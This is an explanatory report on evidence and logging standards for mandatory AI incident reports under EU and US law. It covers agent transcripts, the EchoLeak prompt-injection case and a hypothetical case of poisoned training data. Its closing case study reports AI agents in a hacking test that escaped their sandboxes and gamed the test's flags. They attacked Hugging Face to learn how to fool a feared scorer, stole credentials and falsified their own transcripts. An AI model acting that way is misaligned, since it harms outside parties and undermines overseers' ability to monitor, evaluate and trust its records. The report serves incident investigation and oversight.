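# Technical evidence standards for mandatory reports of serious AI incidents

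## Incident reports about AI agents and what their evidence must show

An AI incident report is the account a company gives a public authority after an AI system has contributed to harm. Laws in the European Union and several US states now require one after a serious incident, which each law defines by a threshold of harm. Investigators in aviation, healthcare and heavy industry use similar reports to find causes and prevent repeats.

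Many AI systems now in use are agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, to carry out many steps towards a goal. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), a paper on incident reporting that draws on 23 experts, adopts an EU definition with the same emphasis, in which the system pursues a goal with little human interaction and "without step-by-step instructions". When an agent causes harm, the company that built or ran it usually writes the report. The authority then has to decide how much of the report it can check and how much it must take on trust.

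### How an agent runs and who records it

A run starts when someone gives the agent a goal, such as summarising a folder of documents and emailing the summary to a lawyer. A program called the harness sends the model that goal, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of available tools. The model returns text, which may include reasoning and tool calls. A tool call is a request to act outside the model, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the earlier material and sends everything back to the model. This loop may repeat a few times or hundreds of times, until the model produces a response with no tool calls or something interrupts the run.

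The transcript is the record of that one run. It includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results, according to Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. "Log" is a broader term for any time-ordered record of events that software writes automatically while it runs. The harness writes logs, and so do the mail server, the sign-in system and the database that the agent used.

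Different parties write these records, including two that the EU AI Act calls the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system or model and places it on the market, and the deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity.

| Writer | Typical record | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Transcript, with tool calls and their results | The party under investigation often runs it |
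| Model provider | Its own copy of each request and reply, sometimes with the raw reasoning | It may delete the copy within weeks, or keep none |
| Deployer's other systems | Sign-ins, approvals, emails sent, files changed | They cover only the actions that pass through them |
| Outside services | Orders, payments and web requests they received | Someone has to know they exist and ask for them |

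In practice, most of the evidence comes from the harness's record, which is often just a file. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that ran the agent. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept a log that only the running program wrote. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores transcripts in plain text on the user's own machine, for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage* page. Anthropic adds elsewhere that the operating system's file permissions are their only protection. Storing transcripts this way is reasonable for letting a programmer resume an earlier session, but it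 makes them weak evidence in a dispute.

The model provider's copy of the record could help because the deployer cannot edit it. But Anthropic keeps commercial customers' Claude Code data for 30 days as standard, and keeps none for organisations with a "zero data retention" agreement. The provider's copy may also differ in content from the deployer's. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* documentation, customers can get a summary of a model's reasoning, or an encrypted version to pass back in later requests, but never the raw text. A deployer that builds an agent on such a model therefore cannot supply the raw reasoning, even if it hands over every file it has.

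### Why an agent incident is a chain of actions

For a simpler AI system, an investigator can sometimes document the whole incident by recording the input and the incorrect output. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that an agent incident instead unfolds over reasoning steps, tool calls, memory reads and writes, and exchanges with other systems. Every component may work as designed, and the harm may come from how they interact. The final action may also look harmless in isolation. For example, it is normal for an email agent to send an email, and only the earlier steps reveal that a web page it read contained instructions on what to send and to whom.

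EchoLeak was a vulnerability that researchers reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant would later read the email in the course of its work, follow the instructions and leak confidential data, with no action by the user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the case to separate three kinds of cause, each of which calls for a different repair by a different party. The system factor was that the software around the model failed to filter the instructions. The contextual factor was that an attacker had put a malicious email in the inbox. The third cause was that the model either failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or recognised them and complied anyway. The paper groups both possibilities under "cognitive errors", without assuming that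 a model thinks as people do.

Public information about EchoLeak was not enough to determine which version of the third cause was right. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need the email as the assistant received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the documentation of Microsoft's defences. Microsoft holds all of this. Public incident databases don't supply it, because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions.

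The reporting company usually controls nearly everything a regulator might want to see, but it may still not have enough evidence to explain the incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a financial adviser's agent, built on another company's model, begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The adviser has the prompts, the tool calls and the client histories. The model's maker has the trained model and its training data, and finds the cause in training examples that someone had poisoned. The regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the adviser chooses to pass on. In this scenario, the maker can reach a conclusion about the incident with high confidence, the adviser with medium confidence and the regulator with low confidence.

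### What the evidence has to establish

A regulator reading an incident report about an AI agent needs to know what happened and in what order, whether the record is reliable, which system was running, why it acted as it did, and whether it would do the same thing again.

Whether a record can be believed depends on four separate properties. A record is authentic if it comes from the source it names. It has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was written. It is complete if it contains every event of the stated kind from the stated period. It is accurate at source if the writer recorded what actually happened. Financial auditors already use part of this scheme. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that auditing standards use different tests for whether the recorded events occurred and whether the books omit any.

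Three standard tools help with authenticity and integrity. One is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, so anyone who kept the old one can tell that the file has changed. This check is of little use if the same party holds both the file and the only copy of the hash.

A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from the data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that data, but the signature doesn't show that the data is true.

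A trusted timestamp is a signed statement from an outside service that binds a hash of the data to a time. It proves that the data existed by that time, but not when the events recorded in it took place.

Zhao works through an invented incident in which these checks give different results. A firm's agent is allowed to read one folder, summarise it and email documents. Company policy lets an attachment leave the firm only if a signed-in person has first approved the recipient and the exact file, identified by its hash. The agent keeps its own signed log, an authorisation server run by another team records approvals, and a mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through records deliveries. The server's and gateway's records are independent because neither the agent nor the team that operates it can change them.

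The three records agree for one email. The server recorded an approval at 10:02:11, the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15, and the recipient and the attachment's hash are the same in all three.

The auditor then counts the emails with attachments and finds three in the agent's log and four in the gateway's. The signatures on the entries the firm supplied are valid, but the agent's log fails the completeness check. The cause of the mismatch is still uncertain, because the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route its log did not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

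Another of the emails went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's name, from the agent's own chat window, but the authorisation server has no approval on file. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy, even if the agent's log entry is authentic, unaltered and a correct account of what the chat window registered. For a third email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour while moving storage. Zhao treats that email as undecidable, since an approval may well have been given and its record lost.

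A record can also fail as evidence solely because it is inaccurate. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent may end its run by saying "Your flight has been booked", but it has succeeded only if the airline database contains a reservation. If there is no reservation, the transcript is good evidence only that the model produced that sentence.

A record can be incomplete even when nobody acts in bad faith. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This, or a similar rejection of a badly formed call, happened in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. The transcripts of those runs looked orderly and every line in them was true, despite the missing exchanges.

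Careful reading does not make up for this. In the same study, AI models acting as examiners read transcripts that the researchers had altered in one place. The best examiner flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones, although it named the underlying fault in 91% of runs. A regulator could therefore diagnose the fault correctly without noticing that someone had edited the transcript.

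Answering the other questions requires evidence beyond the transcript. To establish which system ran, an investigator needs the model and harness versions, along with the instructions, tools and settings in use at the time. The model's name is not enough, because the provider may update or retire the model between the incident and the inquiry. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's financial adviser case, the regulator learns late that the model has already changed.

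It is harder to establish why the agent acted. Its reasoning text is often the best clue, but Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always match the process that produced the action. One clean rerun is also weak evidence that the agent would not repeat the action, because agents behave differently from run to run. If an agent goes wrong in one run out of ten, ten reruns in a row will all come out clean about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

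### Notice, report and preserved evidence

A company can't supply all of this on the day it discovers the harm. It helps to separate three things that people tend to call "the report".

In the first notice, the company tells the authority which system was involved, what harm occurred, whether the incident is still going on and whom to contact. The company sends this notice early, and some of it will turn out to be wrong. The full report follows an investigation and sets out the sequence of events, the likely causes and the evidence for them. The preserved evidence is the underlying material, which the company keeps unchanged so that an investigator can inspect it later, though most of it may never leave the company.

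Complete logs are a poor fit for a report because they contain personal data, passwords and trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues also raise the possibility that an attacker could provoke an incident to make the victim's report disclose confidential information. Ezell and colleagues would therefore have companies report redacted logs, the exact model and system version, and a description of the tools, and retain the full logs for investigators who ask.

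Preserving evidence has to start first, even though the documents reach the regulator in a different order. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank AI evidence by how fast it disappears. Near the top is the full text the model was given when it acted, which is usually lost when the request ends unless someone has logged it. Logs last longer, if they exist, and the document stores an agent searches keep changing as people add and remove files. If a company waits for the full report before it secures its records, a 30-day deletion schedule may already have erased them.

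They advise copying such material at a known time and attaching hashes and timestamps to the copies. If the company also includes those hashes in its first notice, the regulator can check months later that the files have not changed since then. The files will still lack any events that the harness did not record.

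## What the laws require a report to contain

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted legal duties to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that cover developers of the most advanced models. The EU and US rules all require a company to describe what happened, but they give much less detail on which records it must keep and almost none on how a regulator could check them.

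The EU's AI Act sets separate incident-reporting duties for providers of high-risk AI systems (Article 73) and providers of the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55).

### Which incidents Article 73 covers

An AI system can count as high-risk either because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Being an agent does not make a system high-risk, so a general office assistant like the one in the EchoLeak case would usually fall outside Article 73, regardless of what data it leaked.

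Providers of high-risk systems must report any "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

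Article 73 requires providers to report harm only if it has happened, so near misses do not count. If an agent prepares a command that would endanger a patient and a nurse stops it in time, the provider does not have to report it.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale, and damage to property only if it exceeds 5% of the purchase price. A disruption can count as irreversible if it destroys essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the duty to report may therefore depend on whether the hospital can restore them from backups.

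The draft also treats indirect harm as reportable. In one of its examples, an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. The test is whether the harm would have happened, or would probably have happened, without the system's failure. But the Commission would leave out harm from "wrong, unexpected use" by users.

That exclusion matters for agents because it is often unclear at first whether the user, the model or an attacker caused the incident. The provider alone makes the first judgment, and if it decides that a customer misused the agent, it may file nothing. The regulator may then never see the records behind that decision.

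Other EU reporting laws also take priority in some sectors. Under the Commission's draft interpretation, incidents involving an AI system used to run a power or water network are reportable under Article 73 only if they breach fundamental rights, because infrastructure and cybersecurity laws already cover disruptions. Similar limits apply to many financial firms and to medical devices. If an AI agent shut down part of a power network, the operator would have to report it under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, sending a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after the notification.

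### Deadlines and the first report

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, also gives outer limits of 15 days in most cases, 10 days for a death, and two days for a critical infrastructure disruption or a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement is, broadly, a breach that harms people in several member states.

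These periods run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The draft guidance gives deployers 24 hours to inform the provider. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. When the incident involves an agent, the company left to report it could be one that has the transcript but knows little about the model.

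A provider that cannot finish its inquiry in time may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report, which is the one that needs the evidence.

### The Commission's draft form

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a five-part draft form for these reports.

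| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Administrative information | Authority and reference number; dates of the incident, its detection and the report; report type (initial, follow-up or final); kind of harm; contact details; reports made under other laws |
| AI system | EU database number; name, description and intended purpose; model; catalogue, serial and batch numbers; software and firmware versions |
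| Incident | What went wrong, its effects and the likely cause; estimated number of users affected; who was operating the system; remedial action; who first reported the problem |
| Provider's analysis | Preliminary findings; first corrective steps; planned investigations; root causes, or reasons why the incident proved not to be reportable; review of the risk assessment |
| General comments | Free text |

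No field requires a log, a transcript or any other attachment. The section on the system suits a manufactured device better than an agent. "Model" appears next to the catalogue and serial numbers, so it probably means the product's model, not the AI model inside it. A provider can enter one software version, but the form has no separate fields for the system prompt, the harness, the tools the agent could use or the settings at the time. A provider could put these details in the free-text boxes but can complete the form without them.

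In Zhao's hypothetical email case, the agent's own log showed three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway had recorded four. If the emails had caused reportable harm, the provider could consult only the agent's log, report three and answer every question on the form honestly. Nothing on the form would prompt it to check the gateway's records.

The form ends with a disclaimer that submitting it does not amount to a conclusion that its content "is complete or accurate". The person who submits it also affirms that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge. This wording is sensible for a notice due within days, since a company might otherwise wait until it was certain. But the form uses the same wording for the final report, when the company has had time to check.

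The Commission released the form and the draft guidance on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its notice *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December. The draft still contains placeholders where examples should go.

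### Changes to the system after an incident

Article 73 requires the provider to investigate without delay after reporting an incident. The article's one rule that directly protects evidence bars the provider from altering the AI system during that investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities.

In its draft guidance, the European Commission interprets this rule broadly. It lists software updates, new configurations, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files among the changes that count. Under this interpretation, a provider has to notify the authority before rewriting an agent's system prompt after an incident.

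Even so, once the provider has given notice, Article 73 does not require it to wait for permission or to save a copy of the old version. This is reasonable because an agent that is still causing harm needs a quick repair. A rule requiring the provider to save a copy before the repair would also protect the evidence, but neither the article nor the draft contains one.

The rule also binds only the provider of the high-risk system. If the agent runs on another company's model, that company remains free to change the model and may not know about the incident. The draft is also unclear about automatic deletion. It treats changes that affect the "availability of data" as alterations, which could include a deletion schedule left running, but it doesn't give that example.

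### Which logs companies must keep

Three other articles of the Act cover logging. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks, support the provider's monitoring after sale and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

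Six months is much longer than Anthropic's standard 30-day retention period for Claude Code data, and would usually be long enough for an authority to receive a first report and ask for the logs. But some harms, such as a hiring agent's bias against one group of applicants, could easily take longer than six months to notice.

Article 12 is also vague about what to log. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record, among other things, the period of each use and the input data that led to a match. For all other high-risk systems, the provider decides which events are relevant. Article 12 does not mention the model's reasoning, the full text the model received at each step, or even an agent's tool calls, which are an obvious choice because they are how the agent acts on the world.

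### Which duties apply now

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, of the Act. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, as well as Articles 12, 19 and 26. Providers and deployers therefore have no duty to keep logs under those articles yet.

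The regulation did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 73, so the article still applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, describes the change as bringing the reporting duty forward for AI in regulated products. The original Act delayed the obligations for those systems until August 2027, but the new wording delays only their Chapter III obligations.

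On paper, the duty to report is in force, but it is hard to say whom it binds because the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. Under Article 111(2), which the regulation also amended, the Act now covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the Chapter III date only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Read literally, this exempts almost every high-risk system now in use from Article 73 as well. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

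The opposite reading, that Article 73 already applies, also has support. The lawmakers listed the specific provisions they were postponing and left Article 73 off the list, and a company can already work out whether its product fits a category in Annex III. Recital 40 explains the postponement without mentioning Article 73, so it does not settle which reading is correct. A provider whose hiring agent caused serious harm today would be wise to report it, since Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for breaching the reporting duty at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the provider might have no logs to support its report, and the Act would not yet require it to keep any.

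### When the report goes to the AI Office

Providers normally report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Under Article 75(1a), added by the 2026 regulation, they report instead to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI, if the same company or corporate group develops both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is based on. They also report to the AI Office if the high-risk system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still receive reports about systems for critical infrastructure and regulated products, and about some systems used by banks, police and courts.

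If OpenAI sold a recruitment agent that ran on its own model, it would report a serious incident to the AI Office. A recruitment firm that built a similar agent on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority. In that case, OpenAI would have no duty to report under Article 73, even though it holds the evidence about the model.

The deadlines are the same as under Article 73, and the first report may likewise be incomplete. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred.

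Under Article 75a, the AI Office can also order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance, and to give the Office access to the AI system. Such an order cannot recover what the company has already deleted. If a company notices an incident 20 days after the agent's run and reports it 15 days later, a log that is deleted after 30 days will have been gone for five days when the report arrives.

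### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The second EU duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models on the market. Article 55(1)(c) requires them to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures, without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the 2026 regulation did not postpone it. For most agents built on leading models, it is therefore the EU duty that most clearly applies today, although it binds the model's provider, not the company that deployed the agent.

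The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, sets out what a provider that follows the code has to report:

1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
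5. a description of the available material that shows the model's involvement
6. what the provider has done or intends to do about it
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed
9. related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses

The first seven items belong in the initial report, and the provider must note any information that is missing. This improves on the Article 73 form, because a regulator who can see a gap knows what to ask about. The fifth item helps in the same way by requiring the provider to describe what evidence exists, though not to hand it over.

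The deadlines resemble those in Article 73: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Unlike Article 73, it also sets deadlines for later reports, with updates every four weeks until the provider has resolved the incident and a final report within 60 days after that.

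Providers must keep their documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. According to act legal's summary, the Commission requires this because early signs of an incident are "often dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost". The rule applies to records a provider has collected, but it does not clearly require the provider to store every transcript in case one later matters. Such a duty would be hard to reconcile with the "zero data retention" agreements that some customers have.

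The Commission has also published a form for these reports. The entry *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* in the Digital Policy Alert tracker dates it to 4 November 2025 and describes its fields as following the code. According to act legal, the form has no clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This omission is odd for a three-stage process and could make it harder to see how a company's account changed over time.

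Companies have already used this channel. OpenAI told the AI Office about an incident in July 2026 in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into part of another company's systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. In an open letter described in the same newsletter, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

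### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The law's triggers are mostly narrower than the EU's. They cover death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. They also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The law would not require a report if an agent wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants.

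A fourth trigger is broader than anything in Article 73 because it requires no harm. Developers must report a model that uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An investigator would need the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the monitoring records to establish that this happened. The law requires a report to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model.

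New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required a similarly brief report, with the date, the reasons and a short description, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors could check whether a company's logging works before an incident occurs.

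### What companies must tell, keep and prove

The table separates what each set of rules requires a company to tell the authority, to keep and to prove.

| Rules | Tell | Keep | Prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 and the draft form | Harm, dates, software version, likely cause, corrective steps | No list of records, but notice before changes that could affect the inquiry | Nothing beyond an affirmation of good faith |
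| Articles 12, 19 and 26 (from December 2027) | Nothing | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Nothing explicit |
| Article 75a, if the AI Office orders it | Answers to its questions | All data and documents it considers necessary | Nothing set in advance, but the Office can demand access to the system |
| Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Nine items, including a description of the available evidence | Documentation, for at least five years | Nothing explicit |
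| California's SB 53 | Date, reasons, short statement, whether the use was internal | No incident logs | Nothing explicit |

The last column is the subject of a dispute over Article 12. Some argue that the article implicitly requires tamper-evident logs, in which any later change leaves a detectable trace. Their main argument is that Article 12 exists so that people can trace what a system did, and a log that its owner can rewrite without detection is a poor basis for that. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter how they work. The draft guidance on Article 73 counts modifying log files as a change that the provider must notify, and an authority could enforce that much more easily if modifications left a trace.

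The wording of the Act does not appear to require tamper-evident logging. Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events and does not mention hashes, signatures or any protection against editing. Article 15 covers interference by outsiders, but the party with the strongest motive to edit a log after an incident may be the company that owns it. A duty to notify changes to a log also implies that the provider can make them. A provider that keeps an ordinary log file, limits who can open it and stores it for six months would probably comply with the text. Tamper-evident logging is still a sensible way to serve the purpose of Article 12.

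Technical standards could settle the question. Two deal directly with logging: ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that also covers transparency and human oversight. The European one has more legal weight because, once the EU lists a finished standard of this kind in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching parts of the Act. The EU cited the late arrival of such standards as a main reason for the postponement in July 2026. If the final standard requires only that a system record events, providers could meet it with the kind of log file most agents already write.

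## What investigators could establish in the incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show what investigators can establish from ordinary logs. In the best documented case, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outside researchers read the agents' transcripts, and the researchers published an estimate of how much was missing.

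### How the Hugging Face incident came to light

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments, to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. But the agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network, and some used it to post messages to each other and reach the internet.

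The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to an early version of the message board. They let the test continue. |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator access to Artifactory. They rebuild it, and hacking tests resume two days later. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
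| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers, take credentials and download private code. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI's staff to stop the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public. |

OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office. By 1 August the European Commission was discussing cybersecurity with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

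For several days OpenAI did not know that it was investigating its own agents. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI made the connection three days later, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own inquiry. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

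This match is probably the strongest evidence in the case, because it combines records from two companies that had no control over each other's systems. It also depended on luck, since Hugging Face had to notice the intrusion, investigate it and disclose it publicly before anyone could compare the records.

OpenAI already had much of the evidence before the attack began. On 27 June its staff linked the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of this at the time.

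### What METR and Redwood Research examined

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research organisation Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

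The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They could question staff and request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

Investigators could establish the outline of the incident. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

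Investigators could also infer from the transcripts why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They then worried that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to get the test's answers.

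Hugging Face's server logs could have recorded what the agents did there, but not why they did it. Reasoning text can be a poor guide to why a model acted, but in this case the messages that agents sent to one another support the explanation given in their reasoning text.

### How much of the activity the transcripts covered

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, roughly 285 in total. Its staff found them by searching for signs of intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web addresses and the vulnerabilities involved. This is a sensible way to start an inquiry, but it mostly finds the kinds of activity the searcher already knows about.

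After their first visit, the investigators proposed a broader dataset. They offered to continue without it if their report could describe the gap, and OpenAI accepted, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble.

On the second visit, the investigators measured how much of the attack was missing from the transcripts OpenAI had selected. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. A closer search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts contained the writers of about 30% of the attack messages.

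OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The selection rule this time was to include any ExploitGym run by either of the two models between 7 and 13 July if its transcript contained the board's address. The investigators learned only on this third visit, from the wider set, that some agents had succeeded in falsifying entries in their own transcripts.

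They then traced a new random sample of 100 messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Since 99 of the 100 messages came from agents in the dataset, Wijk and colleagues concluded that those agents had produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. They could find the action itself in only 93 cases, so they estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of the activity. In three of the six partial matches, the agent posted the message after its transcript ended. In two others, it posted during a period that a reset of its computing environment had erased from the record.

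A sample of 100 gives fairly good support for the first estimate, though it may not justify the estimate's use of the word "well". If agents outside the dataset had written 5% of the messages, a sample of that size would include at most one of their messages only about 4% of the time. The second estimate has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Both figures compare the transcripts with the message board, so neither would change if an agent had attacked Hugging Face without using the board. Some agents also shared files elsewhere, including through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through Artifactory. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

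Investigators found that the transcripts they received lacked a little under 10% of the activity on the board. Some of that was lost in resets, but OpenAI may still have the missing ends of transcripts that were cut short. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, goes further than this finding in writing that OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the agents' logs.

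### Defects in the record

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators found moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls, and it worked well in most cases. But it was laborious, and a harness could have recorded the times automatically.

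An unknown share of the transcripts also stop early, which may bear on how the attack ended. Around the start of 12 July, a large group of agents stopped at the same time, including every central coordinator the investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The investigators do not know why. A log of who or what ended each run could have shown the reason.

The copy of the message board may be incomplete or altered, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a week after agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory. Those credentials would probably have let them edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to do this but found no case where one succeeded. They think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, but they had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents gained wider control of the servers that ran Artifactory.

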